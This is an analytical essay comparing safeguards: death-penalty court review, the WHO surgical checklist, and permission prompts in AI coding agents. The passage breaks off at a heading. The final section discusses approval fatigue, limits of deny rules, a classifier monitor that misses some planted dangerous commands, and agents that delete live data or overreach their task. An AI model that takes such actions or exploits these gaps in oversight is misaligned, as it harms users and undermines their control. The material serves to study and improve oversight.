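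The evidence about the public is weaker. Weisberg and another legal scholar, Alan Hyde, doubted that people knew enough about legal doctrine to be reassured by it. Few voters could have explained what an aggravating factor was. But the Steikers' argument only requires that people have a general impression that courts are very careful. In their clemency article, the Steikers suggest that news of so many overturned sentences could create this impression even among people who didn't know why the sentences were overturned.

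Another difficulty is that many supporters of the death penalty thought courts regulated it far too much. If the procedures were reassuring, it is odd that the people most committed to executions resented them. The Steikers argue that this resentment rested on the same exaggerated view of what courts were doing. Someone who thinks judges give murderers every possible chance will assume that anybody the state finally executes deserves it. The Steikers add that this belief in meticulous review helped persuade Congress to restrict federal habeas review in 1996.

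This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both trust in the procedures and anger at them would count as evidence for it. A survey experiment would be more informative. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents how many rounds of review a death sentence goes through, and also tell some of that half how often judges copy prosecutors' findings. If the first fact raised support for executions and the second did not lower it, the Steikers would have direct evidence that the appearance of review matters more than its quality.

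Crime and politics are a simpler explanation for the large number of death sentences in the 1990s. Homicide had risen in the 1970s and 1980s, and legislatures responded with mandatory minimum sentences, "three strikes" laws and adult trials for more juveniles. Since punishment also became harsher for crimes without elaborate sentencing procedures, legitimation can't have been the main cause of the general trend. The Steikers reply that the Supreme Court's intervention helped to make the death penalty a test of toughness on crime. This may be true, but it would mean that voters were reacting against the Court rather than being reassured by its safeguards.

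In *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* (2012), Steiker and Steiker say they had attributed the high numbers of death sentences and executions in these years only "in part" to legitimation. By then they also thought the same regulation had helped to undermine the death penalty.

Their claim about the wider social order is the most speculative. To support it, researchers would have to show that people trust other institutions more because of how courts handle capital cases. It is hard to think of a comparison that could separate that effect from everything else that affects trust in government.

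## Why death sentences fell after 2000

American states executed 98 people in 1999, more than in any other year since executions resumed in the 1970s. New death sentences fell from 151 in 2003 to 21 in 2022. Prosecutors and juries turned away from the death penalty while the safeguards were still in place, which would be odd if the safeguards did little except make people comfortable with executions.

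Steiker and Steiker (2026), in *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads*, compare these figures with a forecast they published in 2003. They had expected death sentences to fall modestly, executions to average 54 a year in the decade before 2022, and five more states to abolish the penalty. Executions actually averaged 27 a year, and eleven states abolished the penalty.

### How the safeguards raised the price of a death sentence

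By 2012, Steiker and Steiker had concluded that the reforms they once accused of legitimating the death penalty had also destabilized it. States benefited from the reforms at first. The Supreme Court's approval reassured people after 1976, but many states kept paying defence lawyers very little, and the Court did not overturn a death sentence because of bad lawyering until 2000. The reforms destabilized the death penalty later, as lawyers learned to use the new rules.

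For most of American history, executions followed sentencing within weeks or months. Court review stretched this to years or decades, which weakened the case for the death penalty. A punishment that may come in twenty years, if at all, is a poor deterrent, and the prisoner may be a very different person by then. The delay also gave lawyers time to clear innocent prisoners whom states would once have executed quickly.

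Specialists took over capital defense. Before 1972, the national network fighting death sentences consisted of roughly two dozen lawyers. By 2012 it included hundreds of lawyers, investigators and other experts, who shared arguments and trained newcomers. They concentrated on mitigation, the search for facts about a defendant's life that might persuade a jury to spare him. The American Bar Association's 2003 guidelines called for a defense team that included an investigator and a mitigation specialist.

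All of this cost money. In 2010 California spent about $100,000 a year more on each death row prisoner than on an ordinary prisoner. Cost became an argument for repeal and a reason for prosecutors to settle for lesser sentences, although people had once defended execution as cheaper than a lifetime in prison.

The Steikers thought the most important cause was probably life imprisonment without parole, which hardly existed before the 1970s. It lets a prosecutor or juror reject death without fearing that the murderer will be released. Desai and Garrett compared states in *The State of the Death Penalty* (2019) and found that adopting life without parole had no consistent or significant effect on death sentences. In Virginia, death sentences dropped when the state abolished parole for capital murder in 1995, but they soon rose above their earlier level. That isn't a clean test, because judges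 there did not have to tell juries about the change until 1999.

In the break-even formula, g stands for the extra actions that people attempt because a safeguard exists. The Steikers' revised account implies that g can be negative. A safeguard can prevent wrongful executions by making every execution slower and more expensive, even if the judges who apply it are bad at recognising the wrongful ones. This does constrain outcomes, but crudely, because a poor county may drop a strong case while a rich county pursues a weak one.

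The Steikers say their 2003 forecast missed two causes. They did not foresee how much mitigation work would improve. It later helped save even James Holmes, who attacked a Colorado cinema, and the gunman who attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida. They also underestimated the legal challenges to lethal injection. Prisoners lost these in the Supreme Court, but the litigation held up executions for years, and states struggled to buy the drugs. The litigation was a safeguard that constrained executions without anyone deciding that a particular sentence was wrong.

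### A rotation of lawyers in Philadelphia

Better evidence that procedure can change outcomes comes from the way Philadelphia happened to assign lawyers in murder cases. From April 1993, a court clerk kept a log of people charged with murder who could not afford a lawyer, and assigned every fifth one to the public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make*, followed 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005. The rotation wasn't strictly random, but it left little room to steer particular cases, and the two groups were similar in age, criminal record and neighbourhood.

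Many defendants later changed lawyers, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the clerk had first assigned them. Life sentences went to 26.2% of those assigned a private lawyer and 19.5% of those assigned a defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. By the formal arraignment, the defenders represented 59% of the people first assigned to them and 16% of the others, so the assignment had changed the lawyer in only about 44% of cases. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives the effect of having a defender, which lowered the chance of a life sentence by roughly 15 percentage points. Adjusting for charges, criminal record and other features raised the estimate to 16.

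| Outcome | Assigned a private lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Death sentence | 1.3% | 1.3% | Too imprecise to tell |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
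| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

In relative terms, a defender reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The result for murder convictions is the least certain, because the effect is only about five percentage points without the adjustments, and the adjusted effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. The effect on life sentences holds up both without the adjustments and after the correction.

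The last row suggests how the defenders got these results. They persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, while clients of private lawyers more often went to trial and lost. Money may explain part of this. Private lawyers were paid a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They therefore earned nothing for extra preparation and more for a trial than for a plea. They also had to ask a judge for money to hire experts. The defenders worked in pairs on salary, with investigators and their own budget for experts.

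A lighter sentence isn't necessarily more accurate, since a skilled lawyer can also help a murderer avoid a punishment he deserves. But a clerk's rotation should not decide who spends his life in prison. If similar defendants received such different sentences, many of those sentences were too harsh or too lenient.

The study can't show whether better lawyers prevent death sentences. No one the defenders represented at trial was sentenced to death, while more than 74 clients of other lawyers were. But the comparison is unfair because the defenders had to give up any case in which they had previously represented an important witness, and those cases may have been more serious. About six people first assigned to the defenders were sentenced to death after changing lawyers.

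The Wren Collective noted that defence lawyers in Harris County also carried too many cases. Yet death sentences in the county fell from 17 in 1994 to four in 2014, according to McCord, almost the same as the national decline of 76%. If defence work there stayed poor, something other than better defence must have caused much of the fall.

### Virginia's capital defenders

Virginia provides more direct evidence about death sentences. In 2004 the state created regional offices whose lawyers and investigators worked only on capital cases. In *The Decline of the Virginia (and American) Death Penalty*, Garrett (2017) read the transcripts of all 21 trials from 2005 to 2015 that reached a capital sentencing hearing and compared them with 20 trials from 1996 to 2004.

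Edward Bell's trial for killing a police officer belongs to the earlier group. At the sentencing hearing, his lawyers' case filled seven pages of transcript, and they asked their two witnesses nothing about Bell himself. A federal judge later found the lawyers' work inadequate but accepted the state courts' view that it had not affected the result. Virginia executed Bell in 2009. In 2006 one of the new offices defended John Rogers, whom a jury had convicted of rape and murder. Five lawyers and five investigators worked on the case and called 21 witnesses at sentencing, including a younger brother whom Rogers had tried to shelter from their violent father. The jurors split six to six before agreeing on a life sentence.

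The average sentencing hearing grew from 1.65 days to about four. Defence lawyers called an average of 15 witnesses, up from five, while prosecutors still called about 11, according to Inquirer News' *Virginia study*. Garrett counts one life sentence in the 20 earlier trials and 11 in the 21 later ones.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The earlier transcripts came from the files of the Virginia Capital Resource Center, which represents death row prisoners and would have had little reason to keep records of trials that ended in life sentences. Even the single exception, the case of Percy Walton, is doubtful. A judge did sentence him to death, and he survived because of a commutation in 2008.

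In Garrett's list of the later trials, hearings that ended in death averaged 5.5 days, and those that ended in life imprisonment averaged about 2.5. Judges sitting without a jury chose life in seven of eight cases, while juries chose death in nine of 13. Worse crimes may need longer hearings, so these figures don't mean that mitigation evidence backfired. But they make it harder to credit longer hearings with saving people, and they suggest that the new offices mattered most before trial.

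Prosecutors kept filing capital charges at a fairly steady rate, but they now settled almost all of them through plea bargains. A well-funded defence team gave them reason to settle, because it meant a long trial that they might lose. The defence alone cost nearly $750,000 in Joshua Andrews's trial, which ended in a death sentence, and about $105,000 in the case of Xenia Morgan, who pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

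Evidence from other states gives Garrett's explanation some support. In 2001, North Carolina set up a statewide office to choose and supervise capital defence lawyers, and its death sentences fell sharply. Florida had no such office and capped the basic fee for appointed lawyers at $3,500. Its death sentences fell to fewer than ten a year by 2004 but rose to 17 in 2012. However, North Carolina's decline began in 2000, before the office existed, and from 2002 prosecutors there could choose not to seek death in eligible cases. Florida also let juries recommend death without being unanimous.

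In a broader comparison of states, Desai and Garrett found that state-funded capital defence was associated with fewer death sentences far more consistently than falling homicide was. Some of this correlation may arise because states where support for executions is already falling are more willing to pay for good defence lawyers. Still, together with the Philadelphia results, the comparison is good evidence that defence lawyers changed outcomes and did not merely make trials look fairer.

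### Bans, and deciding whom they cover

A ban takes the choice of a death sentence away from prosecutors and juries. In Atkins v. Virginia (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and in Roper v. Simmons (2005), it barred the execution of anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime.

McCord and the criminologist Talia Roitberg Harmon tried to measure how much such limits contributed to the fall in death sentences between 1994 and 2014. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, they attributed just over half of the fall to a smaller number of murders that qualified for the death penalty. Lower murder rates, the two bans and abolition in six states all reduced that number. They attributed the rest to discretionary decisions in cases that still qualified. The figure of just over half overstates the effect of the legal limits because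 it includes the effect of lower murder rates.

Roper is also easier to apply than Atkins, because a birth certificate will usually show whether it covers a defendant. Atkins requires someone to judge how well a person reasons and copes with daily life, often from old school records and conflicting expert testimony. It can therefore protect only the defendants whom this procedure identifies as intellectually disabled.

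Walton's case shows how a safeguard can fail. Experts had agreed that he was intellectually disabled and schizophrenic, and he told a psychiatrist that he would come back to life soon after his execution. A federal appeals court rejected his Atkins claim because he had not alleged enough facts to show an IQ of 70 or less before he turned 18. Garrett argues that a 2014 Supreme Court decision would now forbid that reasoning. Brandon Hedrick had scored 76 in a test by the state's psychologist. His later lawyers argued that the score might be wrong and asked for a new evaluation, but he never received one, and Virginia executed him in 2006.

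Virginia became the first Southern state to abolish the death penalty in March 2021, almost ten years after its last death sentence (Garrett, 2021, *The End of the Virginia Death Penalty*). Abolition therefore ended few prosecutions that would have led to a death sentence, but it stopped later prosecutors from seeking death sentences again.

### Fewer murders, exonerations and opinion

A fall in murders can explain only part of the decline in death sentences. Homicide fell steeply in the 1990s, and death sentences followed about a decade later, but the number of death sentences per murder also fell. *The American Death Penalty Decline* (Desai, Garrett and Jakubow, 2017) found that counties with more homicides, more white victims, or many previous death sentences imposed more death sentences. The last finding suggests that habit matters, and that a county that stops seeking death sentences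 may not easily start again.

The Marshall Project's *What's Behind the Decline in the Death Penalty* (2017) adds that DNA exonerations made people fear executing the innocent, and that voters in Houston and Philadelphia replaced district attorneys who had championed the penalty. Exonerations probably influenced people more through national news than through local experience. Virginia had cleared only one death row prisoner, Earl Washington, and his case did not directly change the state's death penalty rules. In North Carolina, capital defence lawyers who interviewed mock jurors heard growing concern about wrongful convictions.

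### Florida's record year

Executions have started to rise again. States carried out 25 in 2024 and substantially more in 2025, and by late 2026 Florida alone had reached a state record of 20 in a single year. Juries did not drive this increase, since juries and judges together imposed only 26 new death sentences nationally in 2024. Gallup has since found that just 49% of Americans support the death penalty.

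Executions can rise while death sentences stay rare because old sentences remain in force. Florida had almost 400 people on death row in 2016, so a governor who wants more executions can sign more warrants without any new death sentences. Better trial defence does little for prisoners tried decades ago. Many of Florida's death row prisoners were also sentenced under a law that the Supreme Court struck down in 2016. That law treated the jury's vote as advice and did not require it to be unanimous.

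Few of these prisoners were executed, partly because officials chose not to use a power they still had. The courts may restrain them less in future. In *Abolition in Waiting* (2023), the Steikers say the Supreme Court seems eager to discourage last-minute appeals and clear obstacles to executions. They now think it may abandon the test of "evolving standards of decency" on which Atkins and Roper rest. If it did, even those bans would be open to challenge, so a substantive limit lasts only while judges or legislators are willing to keep it.

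President Biden's commutations are harder to undo than a governor's decision to stop signing warrants, which leaves every sentence in place for a successor to carry out. Biden reduced the sentences of 37 federal prisoners, leaving fewer than five on federal death row when Donald Trump returned to office promising more executions. Trump's prosecutors can seek new death sentences, but they cannot restore the 37 that Biden commuted.

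## The surgical safety checklist

Surgeons also take irreversible actions, but hospitals perform enough operations for researchers to measure the effect of adding a safeguard. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams. Some of its items target errors that should never happen, such as operating on the wrong person or leaving a sponge inside a patient. *Surgical checklists* reports more than 9,000 such cases in the United States between 1990 and 2010, in which 6.6% of patients died and 32.9% were permanently injured.

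### Three pauses

The surgical team stops three times during an operation, and its members confirm each item on the checklist aloud. The list below follows *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which reported the first large test of the checklist.

| Pause | What the team confirms aloud | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | The patient has confirmed their name, the operation, the site and their consent, and the site is marked | Operating on the wrong person or the wrong side |
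| | The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working | Missing a fall in the patient's oxygen |
| | Everyone knows about allergies, and someone has assessed the airway | A drug reaction, or trouble breathing under anaesthetic |
| | Drips and fluids are ready if heavy bleeding is likely | Replacing lost blood too slowly |
| Time out, before the first cut | Everyone's name and role | Staff keeping quiet about a problem among strangers |
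| | The patient, site and operation, again | Operating on the wrong person or the wrong side |
| | The concerns of the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses | One person knowing of a risk that the others don't |
| | The patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and the right scans are on display | Infection, or working from another patient's scan |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | The needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete | Leaving something inside the patient |
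| | Any specimen carries the right name | Giving a patient someone else's test result |
| | Equipment faults and concerns about recovery | Reusing faulty equipment, or missing a warning sign on the ward |

### Eight hospitals, before and after

Haynes and colleagues recorded the results of 3,733 operations in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They then introduced the checklist and recorded the results of another 3,955. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

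Better use of antibiotics probably explains part of this. The share of patients who received them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. At one hospital it rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist. The new team discussions, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have helped. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, so something unrelated to the checklist may also have been responsible. For example, staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Accounting for whether an observer was in the room didn't change the results, but staff knew about the study either way.

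### Ontario's mandate

Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks of these results. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences could be due to chance.

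The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, but it may still have been real. If it was, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in 106,370 operations. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but it is compatible with a smaller benefit that would easily justify a few minutes per operation.

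There is also no sign that the checklist encouraged surgeons to operate more. The number of operations in the study fell slightly, though a few months may be too short to see such an effect.

### A randomized trial in Norway

Neither of these studies had a comparison group. Assigning individual operations at random is difficult, because staff who use the checklist in the morning may remember its steps during an afternoon operation that is meant to go without it. A trial in India did randomize 700 patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review, reports that deaths fell in that trial but the overall complication rate did not, and warns that staff knew which patients were in which group.

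*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. The researchers drew lots to decide the order in which the specialties would start using the checklist. For three months none of them used it. One specialty then adopted it, and the others followed at intervals of three to four weeks. The researchers could compare each specialty with its own earlier results and with specialties that were still waiting. If complications were falling for a reason other than the checklist, they should have fallen in the waiting specialties too.

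Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the second figure counts only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Including the 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of it raises the figure to 12.4%, which is fairer because teams may skip the checklist in the most difficult cases.

These two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations, well below 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, but the mix of patients had also changed. Orthopaedic operations, which had relatively few complications, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a complete checklist. After adjusting for specialty, urgency and other differences, the researchers still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist. That analysis also left out the 820 operations.

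| Study | Design | Operations | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals | 7,688 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 215,711 | 3.86% → 3.82% (could be chance) | 0.71% → 0.65% (could be chance) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Stepped-wedge randomized trial | 5,295 | 19.9% → 12.4% | 1.6% → 1.0% (complete checklists only; could be chance) |

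### Why the results differ

The Norwegian trial was too small to settle whether the checklist saves lives, since only about 28 patients died before it was introduced and 20 after. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a big effect, but its patients were at lower risk. About 61% had day surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the eight-hospital study. At the four hospitals in that earlier study that were in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. The results there therefore differ from Ontario's mainly on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at those four hospitals. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than the data gathered by trained collectors in the earlier study, so they may have missed an improvement.

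Surgery tends to get safer over time, which can make a checklist look more effective than it is. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, reports that Scotland's death rate after surgery was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals adopted the checklist, by 0.069 while they were adopting it and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no similar improvement. This is good evidence that something changed in operating rooms, but Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the figures can't isolate the checklist's effect. A trend towards safer surgery can't explain Ontario's disappointing result, since it would have made the checklist look more effective.

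Training and leadership probably mattered too. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader for the project, support from management and a visit from the lead researchers. Ontario didn't require team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals reported an educational programme or other special effort. Those programmes may have involved little training. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario, and found that many had received little training. A nurse in Nova Scotia recalled that "a memo went out to everybody that it was gonna be starting".

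### Boxes ticked and steps performed

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. In *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL)* (2023), Cambridge Memorial Hospital reported completing it in all 3,958 cases in the first half of 2016. Some staff told Gagliardi and colleagues that coworkers marked incomplete checklists as complete. An Ontario surgeon explained that if a nurse left the box blank, a manager would ask "how come this case went ahead". Only about one in 18 of the people invited took part in the interviews, so the interviews can't show how common this was.

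Video recordings provide better evidence. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared videos of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' medical records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the videos showed that they had completed 47%.

| Item | Completed on video | Completed in the record |
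|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time out | 45 | 45 |
| Surgeon's concerns | 31 | 41 |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 10 | 40 |
| Needle, sponge and instrument count, at sign out | 15 | 42 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |

The typical time out lasted about 42 seconds and was supposed to cover eight items. Teams held a sign out in 36 operations, but nurses recorded sign outs for 42 operations.

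The gap exists partly because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the oximeter without mentioning it. They had also counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often so early that the count might no longer be right when the surgeon closed the wound. The records may therefore be more accurate about what staff did than about what they told each other. The study covered only one operating room, but a broader review, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found a similar pattern. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but varied widely in how much of it they completed.

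Human observers are also an imperfect standard. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, nurses and medical students who observed time outs produced significantly different results on 10 of 11 items.

Incomplete use of the checklist could explain some of Ontario's result, but probably not all of it. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Suppose the same was true in Ontario, and each complete checklist worked as well as in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. Ontario's deaths would then have fallen by about 18% (0.39 × 0.47), which is just within the Ontario study's margin of error. Complications would have fallen by about 14% (0.39 × 0.36), but the study's confidence interval excludes a fall of much more than 10%. Incomplete use could still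 be the whole explanation if the administrative records missed an improvement or if completion was even lower than in the Dutch hospital.

Compared with before the checklist, the odds of death at the Dutch hospital were 77% lower when teams completed it and 57% higher when they didn't use it at all. Teams are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is already close to death, so these figures are not strong proof that completing it saves lives. A 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations.

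Hospitals can get staff to complete the checklist more often. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, reports that one children's hospital raised completion from 30% to 96% of operations in two years by adapting the checklist to local needs and clarifying who should do what. In another study of children's surgery, *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, staff typically covered five of six items when a parent was present and two when no parent was. Parents know their child's name and allergies and have good reason to listen. Staff may also have skipped more items in urgent cases that left no time to bring a parent in, although the study excluded emergencies.

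Much of the newest research still measures whether staff complete the checklist rather than whether patients are harmed. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026) reports that staff at a hospital in Sudan had recorded team introductions in only 22 of 101 operations before a retraining programme. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) links checklists to fewer complications and deaths in heart surgery, but it is a narrative review, not a new trial.

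### Reminders and judgment

Antibiotics are the best case for a checklist because surgeons agree on when to give them, anyone can check the time, and busy people forget. A spoken reminder can therefore change what happens to the patient, and the large rise in correct timing suggests that it did. The same reasoning applies to counting sponges or checking a patient's name, but none of the three main studies reported whether wrong-site operations became less common. These errors are so rare that even the Ontario study might have been too small to detect a change.

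The checklist is less useful when people disagree about the right answer. It covers whether the patient has consented to the operation, but not whether the operation is a good idea. A surgeon who underestimates the risk can complete every item and still harm the patient. Legislators who wrote criteria for death sentences faced the harder problem of guiding decisions when people disagree about the right answer.

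The discussion items fall somewhere in between. A checklist can prompt an anaesthetist to mention a worry about the patient's heart, but the surgeon still has to decide whether to go ahead.

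## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A surgical team goes through its checklist once per operation, but a programmer using an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. These are ideal conditions for approval fatigue. They also make it easy to plant errors among the actions and test whether the programmer catches them.

### What the user can click

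In its manual mode, Claude Code pauses for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command ("npm test"). The user can run the command, run it and stop future prompts for commands that begin the same way, run it and let an automated reviewer make later decisions, or refuse.

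The second choice saves an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. The rule covers future sessions in the same project, so a single click can approve a command the agent runs months later. Users can also write ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block matching commands. A deny rule checks only the wording of a command, so it is a weaker limit than it appears. Anthropic warns that it isn't a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach.

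Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts, and Anthropic tells users to use it only on isolated machines. The first time someone turns it on, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does unchecked. Claude Code still prompts before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's whole home folder, and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Users can turn off this check too, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS".

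### Getting rid of the prompts

The number of users who turn off permission prompts is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, which doesn't show whether anyone reads the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips the prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction to the operating system).

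In June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written their own allow rules for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. Together, about 48% of active users had allowed almost any action if these are shares of all users, or about 24% if they are shares of those with rules. Human review catches none of the harmful commands these rules allow, however carefully the same people read their other prompts.

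Independent surveys also suggest that many people don't read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

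People may still pay more attention to riskier requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they could approve many harmless requests without reading them closely and still stop a dangerous one.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, planted dangerous commands to test whether people would refuse them at permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

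Anthropic also ran the commands past the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone caught 800 commands and the testers alone caught six, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
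|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester's judgment to the classifier's would raise the total from 937 to 943, a smaller gain than even the testers' low catch rate would suggest. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16 rather than 6. A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, which is the overlap Ghanem warned about.

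Letting users overrule the classifier may be risky. Claude Code lists the actions it has blocked, and the user can approve them for another attempt. In the same counts, the testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier would have stopped (800 of 937). Someone who knew about the block would probably be more careful, but the study didn't measure how much.

By the break-even condition, a gate stops helping once people attempt enough extra errors to replace the ones it catches:

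| Reviewer | Catch rate | Errors attempted can grow to |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 1.05 times |
| Tester, whole study | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Tester early in a session | About 17% | 1.20 times |
| Classifier | 89% | 9 times |

If prompts make people just 16% more willing to let an agent try something dangerous, that cancels the benefit of the average tester's review. But manual prompts slow the agent, so they may prevent some errors simply by reducing how much work it does, much as expensive trials reduced executions.

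### How far to trust the comparison

A programmer whose own files are at stake would probably check more carefully than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler.

Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so people who were careless from the start may have received a disproportionate share of the late prompts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant several commands in each session and compare each tester's early and late performance.

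Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that people approve prompts without thinking, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

In an independent experiment, people did much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and referred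 the rest to the participant, who blocked 53.9%.

Several differences could explain the higher rate. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do and made at most 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an unauthorised action. Some of those actions were easy to judge, although others were arguably welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. The results suggest that human review fails badly when prompts are technical and dangerous requests are rare, as is usual in coding.

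Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so manual sessions may involve more live systems that an agent can damage. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so its results depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode included five seriously harmful ones, but the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions. Seriously harmful sessions would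 make up about 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions, flagged or not, for similar kinds of work.

### Why plans get more attention than commands

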